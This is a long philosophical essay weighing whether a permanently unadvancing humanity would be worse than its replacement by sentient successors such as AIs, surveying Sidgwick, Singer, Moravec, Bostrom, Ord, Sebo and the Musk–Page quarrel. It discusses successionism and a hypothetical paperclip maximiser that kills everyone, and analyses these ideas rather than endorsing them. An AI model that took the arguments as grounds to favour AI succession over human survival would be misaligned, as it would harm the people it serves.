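# Whether non-human sentience is valuable in itself, and whether an unadvancing humanity would be worse than its replacement

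## The two futures and the questions they raise

Since at least the 1920s, people who write about technology have discussed the ethical question of whether a good future must include human beings. The question is clearest as a comparison between two futures. In one, the plateau, humans survive for a very long time but never advance again, and their machines, medicine and bodies stay roughly as they are. In the other, the replacement, humans are gone and different beings who feel and flourish live in their place. Those beings count as humanity's successors whether or not humans made them.

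The comparison depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Consciousness is broader and means having any experience at all, including neutral ones. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient.

Many people would prefer a future in which both humans and their successors flourish, and nothing obviously rules that out. The comparison deliberately excludes this future because people who can have both don't have to find out which one they value.

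### The plateau

On the plateau, technology stops advancing and people stop remaking the human body, but they still fall in love, bring up children, write songs and argue about politics. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal wondered whether humanity, once it had satisfied its bodily needs, would settle down like the social insects to "an eternity of methodical enjoyment". He thought such a stable state quite possible but set it aside because he wanted to write about development.

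His phrase presupposes that an unadvancing humanity would be comfortable, and the comparison with its replacement depends a good deal on that. If humanity stopped at the living standard of a prosperous town today, later generations would still have long lives, pain relief and leisure. If it stopped at the level of a seventeenth-century farming village, many children would keep dying, and no vaccine would ever be developed. Someone could easily prefer the first future to replacement, but prefer replacement to the second.

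It also matters who stops humanity from advancing. A population that could go further but decides in each generation not to is in a different position from one whose rulers forbid it. A single founding vote would hardly make stopping the choice of every generation, since people born five hundred years later had no part in it. Some cases are harder to classify. Bernal imagined scientific rulers who would steer the masses into harmless occupations and keep up a "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom", and the people in that society would sincerely say that nobody was stopping them.

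The comparison also depends on how long each future lasts. A steady population of eight billion people who each live for eighty years needs a hundred million births a year. That comes to a hundred billion lives over a thousand years, and a hundred million billion over a billion years. For anyone who thinks that a future gets better in proportion to the good lives in it, a billion-year plateau is a million times better than a thousand-year one, and could be far better than a replacement that died out after a few centuries. For someone who cares mostly about discovery, the extra years may add very little.

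### The replacement

The successors might be aliens who arrive, animals that evolve on Earth long after the last human has died, or minds that humans make. Recent writers mostly have the last of these in mind, especially artificial intelligence. The successors' origin affects the verdict. Aliens would exist anyway, so humanity's disappearance would add only any extra lives they gain by taking over the Earth. A later animal civilisation might exist only because humans had disappeared. There would also be some reason to be confident that these animals feel, because their nervous systems would share an ancestry with ours, which is not true of minds that humans make.

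Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes two extremes. In the optimistic story, AIs with recognisable hopes live peacefully beside humans for a while, some humans and AIs merge, and the resulting society leaves to settle the galaxy, with its own art, science and political squabbles. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only aim is to make more paperclips, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Neither the machine nor any part of it is conscious. Because this story has no sentient successors, it is not a version of the replacement. Alexander expects the default outcome to lie somewhere between the two.

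How humans die out matters at least as much as who replaces them. The successors might kill them, or each generation might have fewer children than the last until a final generation dies of old age. A gradual decline could be lonely and hard for the last few people, who would have no younger humans to look after them (though the successors might), but nobody would have to die early or against their will.

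The remaining possibility is that humans gradually change into something else. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) described how this might happen to one person. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. The patient uses a button to switch control between the living tissue and the program, checking whether anything feels different. If nothing does, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind, its train of thought uninterrupted, runs on a computer attached to a new body.

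In Moravec's account, the person survives gradual replacement. But he also expects that people who had gone through it would edit their own capacity for boredom, merge memories with one another and eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. It is then hard to say whether the original person is still there or a successor has slowly taken their place, and the same is true of the species. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". Bernal had made almost the same remark in 1929. If they are right, part of the disagreement about gradual replacement is over how to describe it.

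Alexander doubts that people will merge with machines by default. His example is chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other work goes the same way, people who merge would still trail the machines, and gradual change would be a less likely route to the replacement than its admirers hope.

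### Four questions

Arguments about the replacement often run together four things that one might want to know:

1. *Value.* Does the successors' sentience have any value in itself?
2. *Comparison.* Is the replacement a better outcome than the plateau?
3. *Permission.* May anyone bring the replacement about, and should they?
4. *Justification.* Could anyone justify it to a given person?

Something is valuable in itself if it is good regardless of whether it is useful or whether anyone else cares about it. A period of happiness is plausibly valuable in this way, but money is not.

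Suppose an island can feed exactly a hundred people. If a doctor there painlessly killed a fairly contented man of fifty, a couple would have a daughter who would live longer and more happily than he would have. Her happiness would be valuable in itself, as hardly anyone would deny. It doesn't follow that the island would be better with her than with him, because his lost years also count, and people disagree about whether a life that would otherwise never have started can make up for one cut short. Even if it can, it doesn't follow that the doctor may kill him. And even if some principle allowed the killing, the man could agree that the girl's happiness is valuable and still ask why any of this should move *him*.

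Alexander offers a case about what is permissible. Scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He would fight them anyway, because they would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, not because human beings have any special status. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to do it by force. The case is persuasive about killing but much less useful for thinking about dwindling, where nobody violates a right. It also doesn't settle which future would be better, since a person may be entitled to fight off an attacker whose survival would have been the better outcome.

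Unlike the other three, justification depends on who is listening. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their present bodily and mental limits. An argument that starts from this view might be sound and still not justify its conclusion to someone who finds the prospect repellent or uninteresting.

### Good for someone, good as an outcome

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Dogs are moral patients on most views, but cars are not. When a doctor cures a woman's migraine, the cure is good for her. It is also good as an outcome, meaning that the world goes better than it otherwise would have. These two kinds of good usually occur together, and then there is no need to distinguish them.

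What is better for individuals can differ from what is better overall when the two futures contain different individuals. If the successors never exist, this is not bad *for* them, because no one is there to miss anything, but one can still think that a world with their happiness in it would have been better. A violent replacement would be terrible for every human alive at the time, yet someone might still call it the better outcome overall. It could be better on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare over all lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so the successors' absence does not count as a loss. Population ethics studies how to choose between such views.

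### Where the question came from

People who judge outcomes from nobody's position in particular still use what Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The phrase comes from his *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Henry Sidgwick*. Sidgwick starts with a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of goods at different times, and the mere fact that one of them comes later is no reason to care less about it. He then constructs a universal good in the same way from the goods of all "human---or sentient---existences", and concludes that, from the point of view of the Universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's unless more good is likely to come about in one case. This standard is impartial because it gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Partiality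 gives extra weight to what is one's own, such as family, community or species. Sidgwick left practical room for it, since he thought that each person serves the universal good mainly by looking after a limited number of others.

Sidgwick (1907) calls it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. Those who favour replacing humanity need this premise, though Sidgwick was not writing about replacement. The weak point in their argument is probably the step from one life to many. Someone who gives up a small pleasure now for a larger one later gets the larger one themselves, but when the two pleasures belong to different lives, somebody else gets it.

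Bernal imagined something like both futures in a single world. He gave his scheme of space colonies and mechanised bodies about an even chance of coming true, and thought that the experts, perhaps a tenth of the population, might alter themselves while everyone else, well fed and at peace, did not interfere. He saw two obstacles, both of which he expected to weaken with time. Scientists need recruits and workers from the rest of society, and they feel part of that society and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. The altered might then reduce the numbers of the unaltered until they were no longer a serious inconvenience, or move into space and leave the old humanity on Earth in a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed. Bernal remarked that this ought to please both sides. It is hard to see how anyone could justify the zoo to its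 inhabitants, since it depends on their not knowing about it.

There is no zoo in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which describes a "postbiological" world where humanity's own "artificial progeny" have usurped it. Moravec did not regard this as oblivion. He argued that culture had been evolving fastest, and that machines could carry it on without human genes once they could maintain and improve themselves. He expected them to become as conscious as people are, but his evidence for that was thin. *After Life* credited the machines of the 1980s with mental lives as rich as those of insects after comparing the computing power of each, and computing power does not show that anything feels good or bad to a machine. He wrote that only "human chauvinists" would see an advantage in an engineered human over a robot. He admitted that the thought of being upstaged disappointed him, and he proposed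 the brain surgery as a way to avoid it.

The question reached a wider public through a quarrel between Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, dates the argument to Musk's birthday party in 2013, while IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which follows the New York Times, dates the party to 2015. Musk retold the story in court in 2026, during his unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. In testimony quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this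 would be fine as long as AI survived.

That is Musk's version, and it suited his case, since he was telling the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's remark. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* gives a more sympathetic account of Page, reported in a Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. In that account, Page argues that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to hold it back. This is close to what is now called successionism, the view that artificial minds should, or may well, succeed humanity. Page's charge of speciesism is about whether digital minds count, and one can accept that they would count fully and still agree with Musk that wiping everyone out is insane. The condition in Musk's version is only that artificial *intelligence* survives, which leaves open whether anything sentient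 would survive with it.

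## The case that sentience is valuable wherever it occurs

Page's complaint against Musk depends on an argument that philosophers first made about animals. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the French had already seen that black skin is no reason to abandon a person to a tormentor. He hoped people would one day see that the number of an animal's legs is no reason either. He thought an animal's treatment should depend on whether it can suffer, not on whether it can reason or talk, since a grown horse is more rational than a week-old baby.

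Peter Singer (1975), in *Animal Liberation*, turned Bentham's remark into a general principle, the equal consideration of interests, which is as impartial as Sidgwick's standard. The reasoning behind it, which one might call the argument from irrelevance, has three steps:

1. Pain is bad because of how it feels to the one who has it.
2. How a pain feels does not depend on species as such.
3. So two pains that feel equally bad are equally bad, whatever species they occur in.

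Animals may still differ in what they feel. In Singer's example, a horse would barely notice, through its thick skin, a slap that would hurt a baby. A harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and Singer thinks striking the horse that hard for no good reason would be just as wrong. He also accepts that humans often suffer more than animals in similar circumstances because they can, for example, dread an operation for weeks. But the dread is more suffering, and it would matter as much in any other creature that could feel it.

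Someone can accept this argument and still favour their own. A father who gets up at night for his daughter's toothache but not for a stranger's doesn't have to believe that her pain is worse, only that he has a special reason to relieve it. Favouring her therefore doesn't commit him to the objection that a pain is bad partly because it is *ours*, though Bernard Williams's defence of partiality, discussed later, starts from a similar thought.

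The same argument applies to pleasure. If pleasure is good because of how it feels, equal pleasures are equally good in any species. The argument doesn't depend on where a being came from, so it also applies to aliens and to minds in computers, provided they feel anything, which is an empirical question.

### A galaxy that nobody will ever see

In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. He used a version of this test against Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Many readers disagree,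 and Moore seems to have changed his mind. In *Ethics* (1912) he wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

Suppose a galaxy so distant that no signal from it will ever reach Earth contains billions of creatures who look nothing like us and who enjoy most of their days. They are no use to humans, and no human will ever know about them. Anyone who thinks this universe is even slightly better than one where the same galaxy is bare rock believes that non-human lives can be valuable in themselves.

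The distant galaxy is a better test than Moore's beautiful world, because it contains creatures who enjoy their own lives, but it still has weaknesses. A person who imagines the galaxy is in a sense looking at it, and may only be responding to a pleasant picture. Moore also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Someone could therefore value the galaxy highly and still think that the same happiness in humanity's successors would be part of a much worse whole, because that whole includes our extinction.

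If the galaxy were filled with tormented creatures instead of happy ones, hardly anyone would say that their existence makes no difference. Someone can consistently think the tormented galaxy is bad and the happy one neutral, but they would then be treating happiness quite differently from suffering.

### Counting and creating

Parents with a hungry daughter have a strong reason to feed her. It doesn't follow that a childless couple has a reason to have a daughter so that they can feed her. Similarly, someone can agree that sentient successors' interests would count if they existed, but deny that their existence would be good. Anyone who recommends the replacement for the successors' sake has to claim that their existence would be good, since the successors don't yet exist and so have no interests.

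Bentham and Singer were mostly concerned with animals that already exist or that farmers will breed anyway, and the argument from irrelevance by itself covers only those animals. Extending it to pleasure makes it apply to lives that haven't started only if "good" means good as an outcome rather than good for someone. But anyone who reads the first step that way has already assumed that happy new lives improve the world.

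Moore's method tests whether it is good that sentient beings exist, because it compares a universe that contains them with one that doesn't. But the result is only the reader's own judgment, and someone with a person-affecting view can judge that the first universe is no better.

An ethic built around avoiding harm gives little reason to create anyone. In *Ethics for a large sentient world*, Birch (2026) argues that sentient beings have at least a right not to suffer harm without adequate justification, and he looks to Gandhi's ideal of nonviolence for a workable version of this idea. The philosopher Gary David O'Brien objected that such an ideal rules out the creation of positive value. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) replies that a nonviolent community has positive value and may need children to carry on its work. But Birch also quotes a 1922 letter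 in which Gandhi denies that procreation is a duty. On this account, people have children to keep a good way of life going rather than because the children would be happy.

Utilitarians, by contrast, often cross the gap deliberately. In a 2023 article that starts from classical utilitarianism, the philosopher Jeff Sebo defended what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion". As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) explain in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Sebo thinks that if we had to choose between humans and ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should bring about the ants, other things being equal. He does not recommend this in practice. He doubts that insects' lives contain more good than bad, since so many insects die very young, and he thinks that they might do worse without humans as stewards. Humans who lasted long enough to settle the galaxy could also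 create many more happy beings than humans who disappeared early. These are reasons to keep humanity for its usefulness, and they would no longer apply if something else could do the same job. In the long run, Sebo expects the best population to consist either of vast numbers of very small beings or of a few enormous ones, such as giant AI systems.

People who care more about excellence than pleasure may reach a similar conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that if humans matter more than other animals because of their reasoning, emotional depth and art, then beings who surpassed us in all of these might matter more than we do. Perhaps we would even have a duty to create them and then "bow out". This argument works only if excellence is worth producing as well as respecting, just as the ant argument works only if creating happy lives is good, which is a question for a later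 section.

### What is good about being conscious

Sentience is the capacity to have good and bad experiences, and a capacity is probably not worth much if nobody ever uses it. Suppose humanity's successors all fall into a dreamless sleep from which they could wake but never do. They remain sentient for a million years but experience nothing, and it is hard to see what would be good about those years. When people say sentience is valuable in itself, they probably mean that the good experiences it makes possible are valuable.

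Thomas Nagel claims in "Death" (1970) that experience itself is valuable, whatever its contents. He sets aside everything in a person's experience that makes life better and everything that makes it worse, and finds what remains "emphatically positive". In his view, life can therefore be worth living even when the bad elements outweigh the good ones. He doesn't see the same value in being alive without experience. He thinks most people would be indifferent, other things being equal, between dying now and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later.

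This could change whether the replacement would be good or bad. Suppose the good things in a successor's life add up to 10 and the bad things to minus 12. The life is worth 3 if experience as such adds another 5, and minus 2 if it adds nothing. With a trillion such successors, the replacement would be a huge gain in the first case and a huge loss in the second, even though their pleasures and pains would be the same in both. Nagel, though, was explaining why death is a misfortune for the person who dies, and he didn't think that failing to be born is a misfortune for anyone. He wrote that it may be sad for the world that Beethoven had no children, but that it isn't bad for the children he never had.

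Andrew Lee's "Is Consciousness Intrinsically Valuable?" (2019) distinguishes the positive view, that consciousness is valuable in itself, from the neutral view, that it is neither good nor bad in itself. Lee prefers the neutral view. Choosing between them requires looking at neutral experience, because any value it has can't come from pleasure. In an interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, uses Lee's example of an organism fixed to the sea floor. It has no thoughts, feelings or desires, only an occasional faint impression of brightness. An otherwise identical organism next to it experiences nothing. Mogensen is inclined to say that what happens to the first matters no more than what happens to the second. He also wonders what claim the first could have on us, since it doesn't want or mind anything.

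That seems right about claims, but it doesn't quite refute Nagel, because something can be valuable without having a claim on anyone, as a painting might be. A better objection is that if each flicker of brightness has some fixed positive value, however small, then an ocean with enough of these creatures would be better than a thousand years of happy civilisation. Nagel's supporters could avoid this by refusing to add up value across lives, or by saying that only rich experience has the extra value. If they said the latter, they would have to explain what richness is without appealing to the contents that Nagel told us to set aside. His claim may owe some of its appeal to the difficulty of setting those contents aside. A person who sits in a quiet room looking at nothing in particular is usually a little comfortable, curious or bored, so it is hard to find an example in one's own life of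 experience with nothing good or bad in it.

### Minds that want things but feel nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers has devised a case that seems to point the other way. His "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens in Star Trek, are conscious, as intelligent as we are, and have intellectual and moral aims, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. By this definition they are not sentient. Yet Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that they matter morally, and says it would surely be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a juicy treat.

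If so, sentience isn't necessary for being a moral patient. Mogensen doesn't think that Vulcans matter merely because they are conscious, since the organism on the sea floor is conscious too. The obvious difference is that Vulcans want things. Wanting without feeling is hard to imagine properly, though. A Vulcan who proves a theorem after forty years feels no satisfaction, and a reader who feels sad for it may have accidentally imagined it with feelings. The case also concerns killing, and it can be wrong to kill a Vulcan even if there was never any reason to create one.

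Some people go further and think that a being could matter without being conscious. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about digital minds, expects vast numbers of AIs to have preferences about how the world should be. He thinks we should take those preferences seriously without waiting for a theory of consciousness. One argument Mogensen explores for this kind of view is that a being with real desires has welfare, because it is better off when it gets what it wants, and that desire may not require experience. He thinks that real desires may need emotions behind them, but there is some reason to believe that emotions could occur without consciousness.

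Mogensen's other argument is about autonomy, which he describes roughly as the ability to direct one's own life through rational reflection. Many philosophers think this requires desires about one's desires, such as a dieter's wish not to want chocolate cake. Some add that those desires can't come from manipulation. If tiny robots rewired a woman's brain overnight and gave her someone else's values, she might pursue them rationally the next day and still not be autonomous. Mogensen isn't sure whether the way companies train AI systems resembles this or ordinary parenting. He suspects that autonomy does need consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need justification and experience may provide it.

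These two arguments have different consequences for the replacement. If a being matters only because it is autonomous, then we may have a duty not to interfere with it, but its life can't go well or badly, so its welfare can't be a reason to create it. If satisfied desires are enough for welfare, then Alexander's unconscious paperclip maximiser may be doing very well, provided that it really has desires. Some people will take this as a reason to think that welfare requires experience. Others might say that only some desires are worth satisfying, but then satisfaction alone doesn't make a life go well.

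François Kammerer has a more radical reason for building ethics on something other than sentience. Illusionists about consciousness hold that introspection misleads people into thinking their experiences have a special inner quality, when no such quality exists. If they are right, this quality can't be what makes pain bad, and the first step of the argument from irrelevance needs another basis. In "Ethics Without Sentience" (2022), Kammerer argues that conscious experience probably lacks its supposed moral importance even on less extreme views that treat the mind as wholly physical. His reason, roughly, is that we believe in this importance because of how experience seems from the inside, and introspection is a poor guide to what experience is if the mind is physical.

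Torture could still be harmful if illusionism is true. Most people are more certain that agony is bad than they are of any theory of what agony is, and an illusionist can say that pain is bad because of what it does to a creature, such as making it try desperately to stop the pain. But illusionism doesn't show that desires should replace feelings as the basis for moral concern. Someone who came to believe that nothing hurts in the way they had thought might instead see less reason to care about strangers.

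Mogensen raises a related problem about machines. A man in a cabin sees a blurred shape on a distant mountainside every morning and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shape has always been a deer, but one day it is a robot deer that looks the same from the cabin, and he has the same thought. There may be no fact about whether he is right, because he never settled what "those" referred to. When people think of pain as "that horrible feeling", they may be referring just as vaguely to something in themselves, which could be a state of their nerves or a more abstract pattern of computation. In that case, it might be indeterminate whether a machine that shared the pattern but had no nerves was in pain. The second step of the argument would still hold, since species as such would still be irrelevant, but nobody could apply the conclusion to such a machine.

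### When others outnumber us

Anyone who bases ethics on sentience has to accept that most of what matters may be happening to non-humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this with insects. Suppose that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for good and bad experiences, and that a typical insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about ten billion billion insects, so together they would have the moral weight of ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive today. Even if there were only a ten per cent chance that insects feel anything, their expected moral weight would be over a hundred times ours.

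The idea that insects feel is no longer eccentric. In research Birch describes, bees groomed an antenna that a hot probe had touched, and stood on a hot pad to feed only if they couldn't get equally good food elsewhere. Fruit flies that scientists had engineered to taste chilli pulled at their mouthparts when they sipped it, and starved to death when they had no other food. This behaviour doesn't prove that insects suffer, but similar behaviour persuades people that larger animals do.

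AI systems raise a difficulty about quality of mind as well as numbers. Many philosophers think that a being which can deliberate consciously at least as well as a human deserves at least equal rights. If machines ever meet that standard, they could soon outnumber us. And if humans claim priority over ants because human minds are more sophisticated, machines with still more sophisticated minds could claim priority over humans on the same grounds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to suppose that the only threshold that matters lies just below us. They agree that common ethical principles lead to a drastic demotion of humanity, but one is tempted to accept the demotion and the other would rather revise the principles. Discussing the review on his blog, Schwitzgebel (2025) also saw a case for a principled conservatism that errs on the side of not spoiling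 things that are already good.

The review criticises Birch and Sebo for not following their principles to their conclusions. Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that we should take proportionate precautions against causing suffering wherever there is a realistic possibility of sentience, and that panels of citizens should decide what is proportionate. No such panel would demolish London to save the insects and other animals that die there every year, and the reviewers wonder why not, since these animals greatly outnumber Londoners. They suspect that the panels protect humans only because the panel members are human.

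Birch's later work on insects suggests a better answer, though it addresses a slightly different problem. He rejects the idea that each insect has a robust right not to be harmed, meaning one that minor human interests can't override. A single aphid doesn't seriously threaten anyone's food supply, so if it had such a right, farmers couldn't kill it merely because there are millions of others. Treated malaria nets would also be impermissible, and without them more children would die. He is more sympathetic to Gandhi's position that a duty to care for someone can override the duty not to harm. This explains why a mother may hang a net over her son's bed. It is less useful for defending humanity as a whole, because Birch grants O'Brien's point that duties of care don't realistically extend beyond people with whom one has personal or professional ties.

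Sebo's reply is closer to acceptance. In an interview in the Norton Learning Blog's *Who Matters* (2026), he says that his case requires only that we can't rule out sentience in insects or AI systems. He had already concluded in *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022) that quintillions of beings deserve at least some moral consideration. He denies that humans matter more than other beings, but defends some human priority on practical grounds. We have bonds with one another, we know better how to help those nearby, and we can't look after anyone for long if we neglect ourselves. He also thinks that humanity is still early in its education, and that we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to non-humans once we could do so sustainably.

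In the 2025 draft of their review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask what that world would be like. Humans might live modestly as janitors on a planet covered with servers that had a one per cent chance of housing a hundred trillion blissful AIs, or they might be the beloved but shackled pets of superior beings. As far as the reviewers can tell, Sebo's framework permits either. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hoped his practical reasons would protect humanity's place permanently, though he never claimed they would. Someone who really believes that the servers may contain a hundred trillion happy lives could also regard the janitors' work as worthwhile.

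One can resist these conclusions without denying that insects or machines count. The argument from irrelevance shows at most that *equal* pains are equally bad. To conclude that the combined interests of insects or machines outweigh humanity's, one must also assume that very small interests in different lives add up until they outweigh large ones. Someone could hold that no number of mildly uncomfortable ants is as bad as one person's agony, and still treat an ant's agony, if ants are capable of it, as seriously as a human's. But most people think it is better to save five strangers than one, so they accept some adding up across lives, and it is hard to say where it should stop. Rejecting the addition of small interests also does little to keep humanity's interests from being outweighed by those of successors who feel as much as we do.

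### A future full of suffering

The same argument that makes successors' happiness important makes their suffering important too, and it is more persuasive about suffering. People who doubt that it is good to create a happy being seldom doubt that it is bad to create a miserable one. If happy new lives add nothing to the value of an outcome and miserable ones subtract from it, then the successors' lives could only lower the replacement's value or leave it unchanged.

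Mogensen discusses two arguments that have led people to see extinction as desirable. One is that humans harm animals. The other is negative utilitarianism, which in its simplest form is the view that we should minimise suffering and that happiness can't make up for it. A negative utilitarian of this kind would prefer an empty universe to either the plateau or the replacement, since both contain some pain. Mogensen takes these arguments seriously but concludes that human extinction would be very bad.

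But a person can worry about suffering without being a negative utilitarian. Sebo doubts whether insects have good lives on balance, and the same doubt applies to any successors whose young mostly die. Successors might also keep other sentient beings, as humans do. Mogensen suggests that if people in the early twentieth century had foreseen factory farming, they would probably have called it wrong, but now it is an entrenched industry. An artificial civilisation could create simpler minds to do its work, and it might create a great many that suffer when they fail if such minds turned out to work harder.

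The replacement is defined as containing beings who flourish. But anyone deciding in advance whether humanity should make way for successors probably would not know whether those successors could feel, let alone whether they would flourish.

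## The case that a humanity that stops advancing loses most of what matters

Nobody doubts that people on the plateau would feel. Many of those who study the distant future still regard the plateau as a disaster, and some think it would be nearly as bad as extinction. The best-known version of this view comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing in a desirable way. He sorts these risks into four classes:

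- *Human extinction.* Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- *Flawed realisation.* Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but later developments ruin them for good.

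A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom expects that such a civilisation could change human biology, build sentient artificial minds and settle space with self-replicating probes.

Bostrom classes "plateauing", in which progress flattens out perhaps somewhat above today's level, as a form of permanent stagnation. He wouldn't call it stagnation if people could develop mature technology quickly and easily but preferred to live simply, because a civilisation counts as mature once such technology is within easy reach. But people who stopped today would be stopping long before that point, so their plateau would be stagnation even if every generation freely chose it.

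Bostrom groups stagnation with extinction because he measures a catastrophe by the value that would have existed without it. Suppose two sisters each stood to inherit a trillion pounds, but one ends up with £200,000 and the other with nothing. They have lost almost the same amount, but the first sister is much better off. Similarly, stagnation and extinction can both lose nearly all of humanity's potential, even though stagnation is far better.

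*The Precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more simply, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or a dystopia from which it can't escape. Ord thinks people might even want some of these dystopias. One example is a world that gives up technological progress completely, so that natural disasters eventually destroy humanity. Another is a world where people deliberately replace themselves with something they don't realise is much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel. So Ord would reject both the plateau and a replacement of this kind.

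Bostrom and Ord think stopping would be so bad for several reasons. A civilisation on a plateau would contain fewer lives than an advancing one could, it might not last, and its people would go on suffering from things that better technology could fix. These reasons rest on very different assumptions, and some establish much more than others.

### How many lives the plateau gives up

If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) more human lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom compares this with two estimates for the part of the universe that humanity could eventually reach. He gives those estimates in years of life, so the table converts them to hundred-year lives.

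| Where people live | Main assumptions | Years of life | Hundred-year lives | Compared with Earth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth only | A billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| On planets across the reachable universe | One planet per thousand stars supports a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10¹⁶ times as many |
| In computers across the reachable universe | A star powers 10⁴² operations a second for five billion years, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ times as many |

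In the second row, Bostrom gives every habitable planet the same population and lifetime as Earth, so the total for a settled universe is Earth's total multiplied by the number of habitable planets, about 10¹⁶. In the third row, his assumptions imply that a single star could run 10²⁵ human minds at once. Over five billion years, those minds would live through more years than all the biological humans in the second row combined.

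These numbers are very rough, and Bostrom admits that some of his assumptions are debatable, but this hardly affects the argument. Even if he has overestimated the number of habitable planets by a factor of a billion, humanity would still give up all but about one ten-millionth of the possible lives by staying on Earth.

The ethical assumptions matter much more. Bostrom supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or on whether the person already exists. He offers these as simplifications, but the last is close to the total view and incompatible with a person-affecting view. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* records another objection, that we have a special responsibility to people who are already alive.

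Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions should still think the plateau is much better than extinction. Bostrom quotes a passage in which Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, contrary to what most people think. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. His argument doesn't require anyone to leave Earth. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so a plateau with ten million billion more people would contain a hundred thousand times as many lives as there have been so far.

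Bostrom suggests a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to help humanity as a whole. They should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A billion years of comfortable village life isn't OK in this sense. If that seems odd, it is probably because a future can fall short of the best one without being bad.

### How long a plateau would last

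The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth assumes that humanity survives for the whole billion years. If the chance of extinction is instead *r* every year, the chance of surviving *n* more years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every future year gives humanity's expected remaining years, (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is about 1/*r* when *r* is small.

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. That amounts to 9.5% a century and gives humanity an expected future of only about a thousand years. The chance of lasting ten thousand years would be about one in 22,000. With a population of a billion, the plateau's expected number of lives would fall from ten million billion to about ten billion.

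Natural causes can't account for a risk of 0.1% a year. Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and at that rate the chance of surviving even one hundred thousand would be less than one in 10⁴³. Ord puts the natural risk at about one in ten thousand per century, which would give humanity an expected lifespan of about a million years. He and Bostrom both think most of the danger comes from things people make.

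A humanity that stopped at the level of a seventeenth-century farming village might therefore well outlast one that stopped at today's level. It couldn't deflect an asteroid, but it would have no nuclear weapons and nobody able to engineer a virus. So the survival argument is strongest against stopping at a comfortable level like today's, which is the version people are most likely to want.

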